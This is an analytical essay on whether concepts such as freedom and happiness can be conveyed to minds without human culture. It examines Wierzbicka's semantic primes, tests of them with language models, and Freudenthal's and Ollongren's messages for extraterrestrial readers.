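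Polish *wolność* is a much more solemn word. Prussia, Austria and Russia divided Poland between them in the late eighteenth century, and Poles spent much of the next two hundred years trying to win back or keep their independence. In Wierzbicka's explication of *wolność*, everyone wants to think that they act because they want to and not on someone's orders. It is very good if people in a country can think this, and very bad if they can't. In a Polish fable, a dog that barks and tears at its ropes is demanding *swoboda*, a lighter word, as *wolność* would sound too grand to Poles when applied to a dog.

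The table gives the components in shortened form.

| Component | Words that have it | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can think this (or everyone can, or everyone wants to) | All nine | All four |
| I can do something if I want to | *freedom*, *liberty* and *volja* in both senses, *svoboda*; for current *liberty*, only if I think it is good | English, Russian |
| I do things because I want to | *libertas*, *wolność* | Latin, Polish |
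| I am not under anyone's orders | *libertas*, modern *freedom*, *wolność* | Latin, English, Polish |
| Nobody can forbid it | modern *freedom*, current *liberty*, older *volja* | English, Russian |
| I don't have to think that I can't | older *freedom*, older *liberty*, *svoboda* | English, Russian |
| I don't have to do what I don't want to do | modern *freedom* | English |
| I can go where I want | *volja* in both senses | Russian |
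| Some other people can't do this | later *volja* | Russian |
| This is good for the person | *libertas*, modern *freedom*, *volja* in both senses | Latin, English, Russian |
| The person feels something good | *svoboda* | Russian |
| It is bad if someone cannot think this | modern *freedom* | English |
| Everyone thinks that this is good | current *liberty* | English |
| It matters very much whether people in a country can think this | *wolność* | Polish |

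Polish and Russian are closely related, yet *wolność* has more in common with Latin *libertas* than with either Russian word, so the differences evidently come more from history than from linguistic descent.

### Is the shared part still freedom?

Wierzbicka concludes that freedom is not a universal ideal, or even a common European one. But she accepts that European languages have a family of related concepts, all of which treat being able to do what one wants as good. Her explications support slightly less than that, because the older senses of *freedom* and *liberty* contain no evaluation. The nine explications share only the frame and some connection between what people want and what they do.

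Even this connection can mean either doing only what you want or being able to do what you want. A man locked alone in a room does only what he wants, because nobody is there to give him orders, but he can't do most of the things he wants. A conscript follows orders all day but may be able to do anything he wants in the evening.

Being able to do what one wants is not enough for freedom. Berlin's slave, who has learned to want very little, can do everything he wants. The explications usually exclude him with a line about other people, since his master can still give orders or forbid things. Eight of the nine have such a line. The exception is the older sense of *freedom*, and Wierzbicka admits that parts of that explication are speculative. Some of her support for it comes from a medieval story in which a blind woman, healed at a shrine, walks home "free" on her own feet. She concedes that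 the adjective may not mean the same as the noun.

If we set aside the older sense of *freedom*, the shared meaning is roughly that people act as they want and others don't prevent this or force them to act otherwise. This is very close to what Williams called primitive freedom. It distinguishes slaves and prisoners from other people, so "freedom" seems a reasonable name for it. But a pupil who had learned only this would not know whether hunger makes people unfree, whether laws protect freedom or restrict it, or why a Pole would hesitate to apply *wolność* to a dog.

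Wierzbicka would probably object to calling the shared part "freedom". She warns philosophers against letting their native language influence their view of freedom, and an English speaker who uses that name may well assume that the shared part includes a right to be left alone. This is a serious risk when translating a constitution, but it matters less when teaching a pupil to recognise the clear cases, provided that the teacher doesn't then rely on the pupil's judgement in unclear ones.

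The agreement between these four languages is weak evidence of universality, because all four are Indo-European and their speakers have read and translated one another for centuries. Wierzbicka reports that Australian Aboriginal languages appear to have no words even remotely like *freedom* or *svoboda*. She presumes that the traditional way of life did not involve the conflicts that produced such ideals elsewhere. Her theory implies that speakers without such a word can still grasp the concept, because a language with words for I, WANT, DO, CAN, NOT and SAY can express the shared part in a sentence or two.

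The differences also call for caution, because much of Wierzbicka's evidence concerns which phrases sound right to native speakers. The fable suggests that *wolność* is an unsuitable word for what the dog wants, but Polish and English speakers might still agree about whether the dog is free. To show that speakers of two languages classify cases differently, researchers would have to present both groups with the same situations.

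McDowell doubted that description can be separated from evaluation, and the explications seem to separate them by putting "this is good for X" on its own line. But the other lines express, in the first person, what a free person can think, and they refer to what that person wants, so they are not the neutral description he had in mind. Anyone who understands them has already begun to see the situation from the inside, which is what McDowell and Williams thought an outsider had to do.

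### Happiness, bonheur and sčast'e

NSM explications of emotion words usually start from a thought. In the four-part template Goddard and Ye describe, the person thinks something, the explication spells out the thought, the person feels something good or bad because of it, and this is how people typically feel when they think such things. For the English word *happy*, the thought is that many good things are happening to me as I want, that I can do many things as I want, and that this is good.

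In *What's wrong with «happiness studies»*, Wierzbicka compares the noun *happiness* with its usual translations, French *bonheur* and Russian *sčast'e*. All three can mean either a lasting condition or a feeling at a particular moment. The table compares the senses that refer to a feeling, which are closest to joy.

| Component | *happiness* | *bonheur* | *sčast'e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone feels something good | Yes | Yes, very good | Yes, very good |
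| The feeling is typical of people who think that something good is happening now | Yes | Yes, very good | Yes, very good |
| It is happening as I want, and I can do something as I want | Yes | No | No |
| Such things don't often happen | No | Yes | Yes |
| I didn't expect it | No | No | Yes |
| I can't want anything more now | No | No | Yes |
| It is very good if someone can think and feel like this | No | No | Yes |

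The English word *happiness* is milder than the French *bonheur* or the Russian *sčast'e*. Wierzbicka quotes a short story in which a priest encourages wedding guests to hug one another, and "happiness" fills the church. She thinks a French writer would be unlikely to call this *bonheur* but might call it *joie* (joy). Many Russians laugh at a translated passage in which an Englishman experiences *sčast'e* in an armchair by the fire with a glass of brandy after a good hunt. Russians also speak of a "piercing" *sčast'e* or of a heart filling with it, which suggests a stronger feeling than *happiness*.

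The words also have different opposites. The opposite of *bonheur* can be *malheur*, a misfortune that happens to someone, whereas the opposite of *happiness* is *unhappiness*, a feeling. As a feeling, *bonheur* can also contrast with *douleur* (pain), but Russians don't contrast *sčast'e* with their word for pain.

According to Wierzbicka, *happiness* once referred to very good feelings that most people had rarely or never, and it weakened to its current, milder meaning in the eighteenth century. German *Glück*, which can also mean luck, did not weaken. She suggests this is one reason Freud could deny that lasting *Glück* was possible while psychologists writing in English reported that most people are reasonably happy. The two claims may conflict less than they seem to.

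English *happiness* also includes a small element of freedom, since the happy person can do things "as I want". Neither *bonheur* nor *sčast'e* has this element in these explications. A pupil that learned about happiness only from English speakers might therefore conclude that it always involves being able to do as one wants. Chinese *xìngfú*, also commonly translated as "happiness", might suggest something else, because it refers roughly to the belief that one is loved and cared for.

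*Joy* is closer to what the words have in common. Wierzbicka, in *Emotions Across Languages and Cultures* (1999), groups emotion words by the thoughts behind them, and the thought behind *joy* is that something good is happening. The three words in the table share that thought and a good feeling. This shared part covers the joy of a child whose mother has just come home, but also mild pleasure at a sunny morning and a spiteful person's satisfaction at a rival's bad luck, neither of which most people would call joy. The shared part of the freedom words gives the right answer in clear cases, but the shared part of the joy words is too broad, and "feeling good about something" would be a more accurate name for it than "joy".

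### Emotional universals

Wierzbicka thinks some facts about emotion are universal. Her 1999 book proposes eleven as working hypotheses. Seven of the hypotheses below appear in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Emotions*, and the one about facial gestures comes from the Universals Archive, a database of proposed language universals.

1. Every language has a word for FEEL.
2. In every language, people can describe feelings as good or bad.
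3. Every language has words comparable to "cry" and "smile".
4. People everywhere link some facial gestures with good or bad feelings, and raised corners of the mouth in particular with good ones.
5. Every language has interjections that express feelings.
6. Every language has some terms for feelings that depend on thoughts.
7. Every language has words that overlap in meaning with "angry", "afraid" and "ashamed".
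8. People everywhere can describe such feelings by their visible signs in the body.

The other three concern further ways of talking about feelings. In *Are there emotional universals*, Junker and Blacksmith (2006) checked all eleven against East Cree, a Native American language, and confirmed eight.

Neither "joy" nor "happy" is on the list of semantic primes. Wierzbicka (1995) argued in *Emotion and facial expression* that "enjoyment" and "sadness" are categories of the English language and cannot identify universal emotions, even if such emotions exist. In *Emotional universals*, a chapter of the 1999 book, she argues more generally that false universals come mainly from treating the distinctions of one's own language as absolute. For example, a psychologist who finds "happiness" in every culture may just have translated every good feeling with the same English word.

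This is a good reason not to call the English concept universal. But "angry" is an English concept too, and it is on the list because every language is supposed to have a word that overlaps with it. *Happiness*, *bonheur* and *sčast'e* also overlap a good deal. By the same standard, Wierzbicka could have proposed that every language has a word for feeling something good because something good is happening. Testing that would require evidence from many more languages than the three in the table.

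Another of her arguments concerns expectations. *A cross-linguistic & cross-cultural perspective* (Wierzbicka, 2004) retells an exchange from a novel by the Egyptian-born writer Ahdaf Soueif. A woman explains to her Egyptian aunt that she left her husband because they were not happy together, and the aunt replies, "Who's happy, child?" Wierzbicka sees a clash between culturally informed ways of thinking. But the aunt seems to understand her niece. She apparently knows what happiness is, and doubts that people should expect it or leave a marriage because they lack it. The two women seem to disagree about how much happiness should count, which is a difference in values.

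In *Key words, culture and cognition* (1995), Wierzbicka and Goddard maintain that languages differ enormously in how they organise meaning but all share a small set of universal concepts. On this view, *freedom*, *wolność*, *happiness* and *sčast'e* are each specific to a particular culture but built from universal concepts, so a foreigner can learn any of them by combining familiar concepts in a new way.

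A nonhuman learner may lack some of the primes. An explication can't help a learner that lacks one of the primes it uses, because primes can't be explained in simpler terms. Wierzbicka claims that primes are innate in humans, which doesn't imply that other minds would have them. Any agent that pursues goals probably has something that corresponds to WANT, DO and CAN, and these make up most of what the freedom words share. GOOD is harder to convey to a reader with no shared language, as people who design messages to extraterrestrials have found. FEEL occurs in only one of the nine explications of freedom but in every explication of happiness. A mind without feelings could therefore follow nearly all of Wierzbicka's account of freedom but not understand what her definitions of happiness are about.

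## How well semantic primes stand up to tests

An explication can convey freedom to every human reader only if every language can express its primes and the explication captures what the word means. Critics of the Natural Semantic Metalanguage have disputed both assumptions. Most of the evidence comes from linguists who study one language at a time, but since 2025 researchers have also tested explications on language models.

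### Finding a prime in a language

To check whether a language has a prime such as WANT, a linguist looks for an expression that has the same meaning in simple sentences like "I want to do this". Goddard (1998), in *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives*, accepts a separate word, a set phrase or part of a word, such as a suffix. Many ordinary meanings fail this check. According to Goddard, some languages have no equivalent of "sun", "hand" or "break", and NSM researchers struck "imagine" and "world" off their list of primes for the same reason.

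Wierzbicka (2006), in *On folk conceptions of mind*, writes that research has established about sixty concepts, including THINK, KNOW, FEEL, GOOD and BAD, for which every language has a word or something like one. This claim goes well beyond the evidence. Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, write that there is some evidence for the primes in over 90 languages, out of roughly 7,000 in the world. Even if a random sample of 90 languages all had a certain prime, as many as 3% of all languages, or more than 200, could still lack it.

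The languages are not a random sample, and supporters of the theory did much of the checking. For example, one study found words for THINK, WANT and KNOW in East Cree, but it was done in consultation with experienced NSM practitioners or under their supervision, according to NSM Approach's *Browsing results for WANT*. An outsider might have been quicker to report a missing word, though that doesn't make the finding wrong.

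Boas (2025), in *Semantic frames as an empirical metalanguage for linguistic analysis*, thinks it is still an open question whether the primes are universal. His main example is Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon. The linguist Daniel Everett reported that its speakers express only approximate quantities and have no exact words for "one" or "two", though other linguists dispute his account. If Everett is right, the list of primes is slightly too long. This wouldn't affect the meaning that the freedom words share, because it doesn't involve numbers. Doubts about WANT, THINK and FEEL matter much more for freedom and joy.

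### One word, several meanings

In Pitjantjatjara, an Aboriginal language of central Australia, the verb *kulini* can mean "think", "listen" or "heed". One researcher concluded that speakers have no way to distinguish the three. Goddard replies that *kulini* has three separate meanings, each occurring in its own grammatical construction that excludes the other two. English speakers similarly use "see" for understanding, as in "I see what you mean", but can still distinguish understanding from sight.

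The German word *wenn* raises a similar problem, because it can mean either "if" or "when" in a sentence about Clare coming home for lunch. Goddard points out that this ambiguity occurs only in clauses about the future. In other clauses, German has other words for "when", so its speakers can express IF and WHEN separately.

The dispute over WANT involves many more languages. Olesya Khanina surveyed 73 and found that their usual expressions for wanting typically have other meanings too, including emotional ones. Some languages always express wanting together with something else. She concluded that the situations covered by the word for wanting differ from language to language, and that WANT is not a universal prime. In *'Want' is a lexical and conceptual universal*, Goddard and Wierzbicka (2010) accepted her findings about the words but not her conclusion. They argued that she had decided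 in advance not to recognise that one word can have several meanings.

This defence could make the theory impossible to refute. If analysts may split any word into as many meanings as necessary, they will find every prime in every language. Goddard guards against this by requiring that the evidence for each meaning come from the grammar of the language itself. But Riemer (2006) objects in *Reductive Paraphrase and Meaning* that NSM researchers use such evidence inconsistently.

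The prime THINK shows how this can happen. Boas quotes Goddard's list of four constructions in which THINK can occur. A person can think about someone, think something good or bad about someone, think a quoted thought, or think that something is the case. Goddard counts these as one meaning, but he counts the three constructions of *kulini* as three meanings. There may be good reasons for treating the cases differently, but a difference in construction can't be enough by itself, so the analyst has to judge.

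The claim that every language has a word for a given meaning is easier to test for some meanings than for others. A language without a word for "imagine" may have nothing close to it, but nearly every language will have some word close to "think". A stricter test would set in advance the evidence needed to say that a word has two meanings, and linguists would apply that standard without knowing which words the theory needs.

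Even if *kulini* has only one broad meaning, its speakers may still distinguish a person deep in thought from one who is listening, just as Yucatec Maya speakers distinguish angry faces from disgusted ones. The broad meaning matters more for translation. Several of the freedom explications include the line "I can do something if I want to". In a language whose only word for wanting also covers liking, the line might apply to things that a person would enjoy but doesn't intend to do. Readers of the two versions would then come away with slightly different concepts.

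### Does a paraphrase capture a meaning?

Riemer also makes a broader objection to NSM. Its practitioners ask how one person can explain a word to another, but he thinks a theory of meaning should explain what happens when somebody understands the word. A good explanation of a word might have no necessary connection with its meaning. This is a reasonable objection to NSM as a theory of language, but it matters less for teaching a nonhuman pupil, because the teacher's task is to explain the word.

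Riemer also denies that explanations succeed by being simple. He imagines a Georgian chemist who knows almost no English and wants to tell him what a Georgian word means. She writes "H2O", and he understands at once that the word means "water". The formula is more complicated than the idea of water and far from universal, but it works because he already knows it. NSM researchers can answer this objection for human readers, because they hold that people are born with the primes. A teacher with a nonhuman pupil would have to find out which concepts the pupil already had, and might do better to start with "H2O" than with FEEL.

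Riemer argues that a theory dependent on its definitions can't treat them as drafts indefinitely. The definitions of *happy* illustrate the problem. Goddard's 1998 explication includes the thought "I don't want other things now", but the later version described above doesn't. Wierzbicka has since used a very similar line to distinguish Russian *sčast'e* from English *happiness*. The adjective and the noun may differ slightly, and researchers ought to revise their hypotheses. But a component that was dropped from the definition of an English word and then used to distinguish its Russian counterpart is weak evidence of a difference between the two cultures.

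Kai von Fintel and Lisa Matthewson, two linguists who work with formal logic, surveyed proposed universals of meaning in *Universals in semantics* (2008). They found few convincing ones among ordinary words, and more promising candidates among grammatical words and the rules for combining meanings. Wierzbicka could agree that universal word meanings are rare, since her 65 primes are a tiny fraction of any vocabulary. The disagreement is about whether even those 65 mean exactly the same thing in every language.

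Riemer mentions an earlier paper in which Matthewson doubted that explications are in ordinary language, free of technical devices. This matters for the substitution test because, as Goddard says in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core* (2002), the test depends entirely on native speakers being able to understand explications. A speaker who finds "someone can think like this" peculiar may not be a reliable judge.

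People seem able to use explications. Vanhatalo, Tissari and colleagues (2019), in *Something bad can now happen to me here*, gave Finnish speakers explications of seven emotion words, including the Finnish word for joy, and asked them to match each one with a word. Most matches were as expected. But an explication of joy can pass this test if it fits joy better than fear or disgust, and telling joy from contentment or relief would be harder.

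### The rival approach of frame semantics

Boas compares NSM with frame semantics, a theory by the American linguist Charles Fillmore. A frame is the background knowledge people need to understand a word. Fillmore's example is "We never open our presents until morning", which makes many readers think of Christmas although none of its words refers to Christmas. A reader who didn't know the custom could understand every word without connecting the sentence to Christmas.

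FrameNet, a database that Fillmore founded in 1997, describes about 1,200 frames and more than 13,000 word senses. Its staff have annotated more than 200,000 examples from collections of real text. The frame for complying, for instance, has roles for a person, an act, a norm and states of affairs that may break a rule. Boas prefers this method because other researchers can check a frame against new examples, whereas NSM relies heavily on the analyst's intuition.

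Boas illustrates the problem with published explications of *stroll* and *jog*, in which the stroller goes slowly and feels something good, while the jogger goes faster and wants to be healthy. But people also enjoy jogging and stroll for their health, and someone can jog over to a picnic table without thinking about health. The example is a little unfair to Wierzbicka and Goddard, because other linguists wrote the explications and used "slow", "fast" and "healthy", which are not primes. But Boas is right that a search through real sentences would have exposed the mistake.

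Frames would be of limited use to an outsider. They describe in ordinary English the knowledge that people bring to a word, so the outsider would already need to understand a good deal of English to read them. NSM is meant to explain everything from a small starting vocabulary, which is much harder to do accurately. A frame for freedom might remind the teacher to mention who is free, what they might do and who could stop them, but the teacher would still have to explain each of these.

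### Scoring explications with language models

Experts can spend weeks or months on a single explication. Baartmans and colleagues tried to automate the work with two small language models called DeepNSM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write more than 440,000 draft explications, scored them by computer, and trained the models on about 43,000 of the best.

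The legality score measures how far a text sticks to the primes:

legality = 10 × (number of primes − number of molecules) ÷ total number of words

Any word that is neither a prime nor a common grammatical word such as "the" counts as a molecule. A 20-word text with 13 primes and 2 molecules scores 5.5, and a text made entirely of primes scores 10.

The substitutability score is a mechanical version of the substitution test. A model reads a passage with the target word hidden and estimates the probability that the word fills the gap, first without the explication and then with it. The score starts from the increase in the logarithm of that probability, so a rise from 1% to 20% adds about 3. An explication gains points if removing its last two lines lowers the probability, because those lines evidently helped. It loses points if removing sentences from the passage lowers the probability, because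 the explication should have supplied that information. The researchers averaged the results over several passages and three models and capped the score at 40. The overall score is twice the sum of legality and substitutability, or zero if the explication contains the word it defines.

The test set had 149 words. The table gives the averages, with ordinary dictionary definitions for comparison.

| Source of the text | Overall | Legality | Substitutability | Primes | Contains the target word |
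|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 13.4 | −4.7 | 12.1 | 8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 6.1 | −0.4 | 6.8 | 29% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 20.0 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 44% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 62% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.3% |
| DeepNSM (1 billion) | 23.2 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 62% | 5.4% |
| DeepNSM (8 billion) | 24.6 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 64% | 3.3% |

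DeepNSM has the best overall score, but the researchers chose its training examples using the same scores. In a blind ranking by human readers, the larger DeepNSM model came first for 33% of the words and GPT-4o for 28%. All these models are now far behind the best available, so their ranking matters less than what the scores measure.

Dictionary definitions helped a model guess the word much more than any of the explications did. Baartmans and colleagues attribute this largely to definitions that contain the word itself, but that can't be the whole explanation, because only 10% of them do. Even if all of those had scored the maximum of 40, the other 90% would have averaged about 9, still more than DeepNSM's 7.3. More likely, ordinary words carry a lot of information for readers who know them, as the three guessing models did from learning on human text. These models are much more like native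 speakers with a dictionary than like a pupil who knows only the primes.

### Translating there and back

The same researchers tested whether explications survive translation. They used Google Translate to translate each text from English into another language and back, and measured how much of the original wording remained. Their main measure was BLEU, which gives higher scores when more words and short phrases match. They picked languages that Google Translate handles less well: Alur and Dinka, from East Africa, Kinyarwanda from Rwanda, Dzongkha from Bhutan, and Abkhaz from the Caucasus.

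| Language | Dictionary | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | DeepNSM (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur | 22.9 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| Kinyarwanda | 35.1 | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| Dzongkha | 19.6 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| Dinka | 24.4 | 25.8 | 32.4 |
| Abkhaz | 26.9 | 25.2 | 33.2 |

After translation into another language and back, DeepNSM's explications were closer to the original than dictionary definitions were in all five languages. Baartmans and colleagues say the DeepNSM models also did better than every other model in every language, but the larger Llama had a slightly higher BLEU score in Dzongkha.

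The small Llama model mostly failed to write in primes, and a third of its words were molecules, yet its texts did better than dictionary definitions in four of the five languages. On a second measure, which compares the embeddings of the two English texts, they did better in all five. Some of the advantage must therefore come from plain, repetitive sentences rather than the primes themselves. To separate the two effects, researchers could translate equally simple texts full of common words that aren't primes, such as "mother", "dog" and "house".

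Round-trip translation can also hide errors. Suppose Google Translate always turned "want" into an Alur word meaning "need", and that word back into "want". The English text would return intact, but an Alur speaker would read that a free person can do what he needs to do. Only an Alur speaker could catch the mistake, and the test didn't involve any.

### Using explications to recognise emotions

A harder test is whether a definition helps anyone classify new cases, which is what grasping a concept requires. In *Faithful by Definition*, Xing and Cambria (2026) built a program that names a person's emotion from a short description of an event. A language model first rewrites the description as an explication with twelve slots. Fixed rules, copied from published NSM definitions, then determine the emotion from the explication alone. Anyone can therefore inspect the reasons for an answer, which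 is rarely possible with an ordinary model.

Xing and Cambria tested the program on only 36 descriptions. It was right about 33% of the time, or on about 12 descriptions, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. When it could decline to answer, it was right 48% of the time. They describe the difference from an ordinary model as insignificant, but a test this small could detect only a very large difference. The errors are also hard to interpret, because the model may have misread the events, or the published definitions may not fit the way people label their own emotions.

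### Primes inside a language model

*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, looks for the primes inside four small models. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's embeddings, which is a pattern of changes in the numbers that goes with an idea, such as something good happening. In a technique called steering, they add this pattern while the model is writing and see whether the text changes accordingly.

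The paper compares the primes with appraisals, which are judgements such as whether an event is pleasant and who is responsible for it. According to one psychological theory, these judgements give rise to emotions. An earlier study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), steered models with appraisals.

*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering directions for all the primes from the models' internal numbers. On one model, steering with a direction built from primes controlled emotion about three times as strongly as the best appraisal direction, and twice as selectively. The model also treated an explication as interchangeable with the emotion it defines.

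It is hard to know what such a direction responds to. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, points out that earlier studies of emotion in models used texts with explicit emotion words, so a circuit that seems to detect grief might only detect the word "devastated". Primes raise the same problem because "good", "want" and "feel" are among the most common words in English. A direction for GOOD is more convincing if it also responds to a story in which something good happens but the word "good" never appears.

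Even a direction that passes this check is weak evidence for Wierzbicka's theory. Any model that predicts human writing well needs to represent what people want and feel, whether or not these meanings are innate or impossible to define. A better test would compare the primes with equally common words that aren't on her list. If "money" or "mother" steered emotion just as well, the primes would have no special role.

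NSM doesn't predict that people think in primes. Goddard denies that people normally build their thoughts out of primes or break each sentence into primes as they hear it. Psychologists had found that people understand "bachelor" as fast as "unmarried man", and he replied that this was no objection, because a word can be definable in simpler terms without the mind taking it apart each time. By the same reasoning, the theory would not be confirmed by a model that used primes as working parts or refuted by one that didn't.

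The steering result does support the narrower conclusion that these models connect emotions with the meanings NSM uses to define them. Models trained separately on unrelated languages would give better evidence about universality, provided their training texts were not translations from a common source. To learn whether other kinds of mind share the primes, researchers would need a model that had never seen human text.

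## Messages written for readers with no human culture

The most literal attempts to convey value concepts to minds without human culture are proposals for messages to extraterrestrials. The designers share no language with the reader and can't point at anything, so they have to teach words like GOOD and WANT from nothing. Semantic primes help only a reader who already knows what these words mean.

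Attempts to build a whole language from a few basic notions are much older. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part I* (2026) describes the system that John Wilkins, an early member of the Royal Society, published in 1668. His word for a cat was *zipi*, in which *zi* stands for beasts, *p* for the fourth kind of beast and *i* for the fourth species of that kind. Only a reader who had Wilkins's tables and could read English would know this. In 1952 the British scientist Lancelot Hogben proposed starting with numbers, which a radio signal can display directly. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal took this approach much further with Lincos, a language he published in 1960.

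### From numbers to people

In the article *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980, first published in 1958), Freudenthal sets out the problem of writing for readers who know none of our languages. He assumes that their minds are similar to ours, even if their bodies are not.

Lincos begins with numbers, which Freudenthal sends as short pulses, and then adds unknown signals. A reader who receives four pulses, the signal POF, two pulses, the signal RIK and six pulses could take this to mean "4 plus 2 equals 6" or "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". Freudenthal therefore teaches "equals" first, with messages such as four pulses, RIK, four pulses. The examples must also vary. Valore (2019), in *Ce qui ne va pas avec la langue cosmique LINCOS*, points out that a reader who saw only 2 > 1, 3 > 2 and 4 > 3 might think ">" meant "comes just after".

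Freudenthal next introduces words for "implies", "and" and "or", and then teaches time. He sends pulses of different lengths, each with its length in seconds, until the reader notices that the number is always proportional to the length. A clock then ticks in the background, so later messages can refer to an event by when it happened.

The third stage is a kind of radio play about human behaviour. The characters can only talk, because Lincos has no words for space or movement yet, and at first they can only talk about mathematics. From their conversations the reader is supposed to learn words for counting, searching, knowing, wanting, promising and being allowed to do something. One character notices events and makes noises but never speaks or counts, and the others call it an animal. Freudenthal estimates that it takes several hundred pages to explain about two hundred words, apart from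 mathematical and logical terms.

### A lesson in good and bad

Freudenthal wanted the play to distinguish good actions from bad ones, so he had the characters judge one another's answers. In the 1960 book, they do this with the words *Ben* and *Mal*, from the Latin for "well" and "badly". Bassi's *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* reproduces a dialogue that begins "Ha Inq Hb ?x 4x=10". *Ha* and *Hb* are characters, *Inq* means "says to", and *?x* asks for the value of x. Hb gives three answers, and Ha judges each one.

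| Hb's answer | True? | In lowest terms? | Ha's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/4 | Yes | No | *Mal* |
| 1/4 | No | Yes | *Mal* |
| 5/2 | Yes | Yes | *Ben* |

*Mal* can't simply mean "false", because 10/4 is a true answer, or "not in lowest terms", because 1/4 is in lowest terms. But several other meanings fit. Hb tries again after each *Mal*, and the conversation ends after *Ben*, so the words could mean "try again" and "stop". *Ben* could also mean "that is the answer I was thinking of". A reader whose people break off a conversation when somebody offends them might even reverse the meanings of the two words.

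Further dialogues rule out some of these guesses. *Communication Against Logical Form* (Latronico, 2008) analyses one in which Ha asks what 100 + 1 is and Hb replies "100 + 1". Ha says that the answer is true but that giving it is *Mal*. Obscure answers are also *Mal*, as are answers from a character who wasn't asked. That last case makes "try again" an unlikely meaning.

Latronico argues that the only thing these cases share is that each breaks a rule of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice later described such rules, including that speakers should be truthful, informative, clear and relevant. Lincos has no words for these rules at this stage, so the reader has to know them already. A reader that had never held a conversation would have no reason to group a falsehood with an interruption, just as McDowell's outsider had no reason to group brave acts together.

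A reader who found the pattern would still learn only which remarks humans accept in a conversation. People who have studied Lincos translate the two words differently. Freudenthal's article uses "right" and "wrong", Bassi uses "good" and "bad", and Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, uses "correct" and "incorrect". Latronico discusses them as "good and evil". The dialogues don't show which translation is best, because a teacher can reject an answer without thinking the pupil wicked.

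### What the reader has to know already

To learn the word for "perceive", the reader has to assume that the sender is sensible and has something new to say. According to Latronico, the earlier dialogues imply that people know something only if someone has told them. Then a speaker, Hb, correctly reports a noise that nobody has told him about, and explains that he "perceived" it. A machine that applied the earlier rule strictly would find a contradiction, and might even conclude that "perceive" means "say something false about". The reader can find the intended meaning only by making that assumption about the sender and then changing its idea of knowing.

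Valore calls this interpretative charity and quotes the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's remark that a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. In *Space Languages*, Eco similarly criticizes Lincos for tacitly relying on how people use questions and answers in ordinary language.

Latronico concludes that Freudenthal could only name things his readers already knew. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) supports this about mathematics, since Freudenthal expected his readers to know it and meant to teach them our words for it. But Bassi thinks that readers who share the fundamentals could learn new mathematics and new rules of behaviour from Lincos. This seems right, because a reader that already has wants and takes part in conversations could discover from the play that humans make promises, or that the loser of a game pays a forfeit.

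Lincos could probably convey the shared part of what the freedom words mean. Freudenthal gave it words for wanting, allowing, forbidding and being obliged. A message could show Ha wanting to speak but staying silent because Hb forbids it, then show Ha speaking when nobody forbids it. Any reader with goals of its own could see why the difference matters to Ha.

Joy would be much harder. If a character said a new word after each victory in a game, the reader could take it to mean "I have won", much as the pupil in the opening case might take joy for a kind of reunion. But Freudenthal says that Lincos can account for the emotional background of behaviour. In his example, Ha learns that Ho may have overheard a remark and asks him to forget it. Ho promises to try, but says that it is easier to forget things you don't want to forget. A human reader will probably sense Ha's embarrassment, but a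 reader that had never been embarrassed might learn only that people can't forget at will.

### Altruism in logic

The Dutch computer scientist Alexander Ollongren designed a second Lingua Cosmica, also called LINCOS, which relies on logic instead of staged conversations. Ollongren (2014) says in *On Modalities in Lingua Cosmica Logica* that it is based on the Calculus of Constructions with Induction, a constructive logic. In such a logic, one may assert a statement only if one can construct a proof of it, and showing that its denial leads to a contradiction is not enough. *Large-Size Message Construction for ETI* uses the logic of Coq, a computer program that checks proofs, and starts with the simple rule that anyone who knows "A and B" may conclude A.

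*Large-size Message Construction for ETI Recursivity in Lingua Cosmica* (Ollongren, 2008) also describes the system as a way to annotate large messages made of pictures or text. A picture of one person handing food to another could mean a gift, a sale or a theft, and a logical note might indicate which.

Ollongren (2013), in *Human Altruism*, sets out to describe some moral aspects of altruism in logical terms so that people can include them in messages. A message could use a simple definition, such as that an act is altruistic if it leaves the giver worse off *and* somebody else better off. The rule for "and" then allows the reader to conclude that an altruistic act leaves the giver worse off. This is an improvement on Lincos because the reader can check the reasoning without following a conversation. But the logic works whatever "worse off" and "better off" mean. If the designer swapped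 the two terms throughout, every proof would still be valid, but the message would describe exploitation.

### Altruism as a procedure

Ollongren's chapter cites a 2011 paper by Douglas Vakoch and Michael Matessa, *An Algorithmic Approach to Communicating Reciprocal Altruism in Interstellar Messages*, which draws analogies between social and astrophysical phenomena. Vakoch had explained the interest in altruism years earlier in an interview with Jones (2002), *Doug Vakoch's And Lands Beyond Beyond*. He described altruism in biological terms, as benefiting someone else to one's own detriment. It includes reciprocal altruism, in which each side helps and expects help in return, and kin selection, in which evolution favours helping relatives.

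The best-known algorithm for reciprocal altruism is tit for tat. A player helps in the first round, then copies what the other player did in the previous round. Suppose that each time a player helps, the helper loses 1 point and the other player gains 3. The totals after ten rounds are as follows.

| Players | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow tit for tat | 20 | 20 |
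| The first follows tit for tat, the second never helps | −1 | 3 |
| Neither ever helps | 0 | 0 |

A reader who can count could work out the procedure from enough examples, but couldn't tell from the numbers alone that 20 is better than 0. If the points measured injury, the same table would describe a feud in which each player avoids a small injury by inflicting a larger one on the other. If the designer showed players switching to whichever procedure had earned more points, the reader could infer that they were trying to get points, but not why they wanted them.

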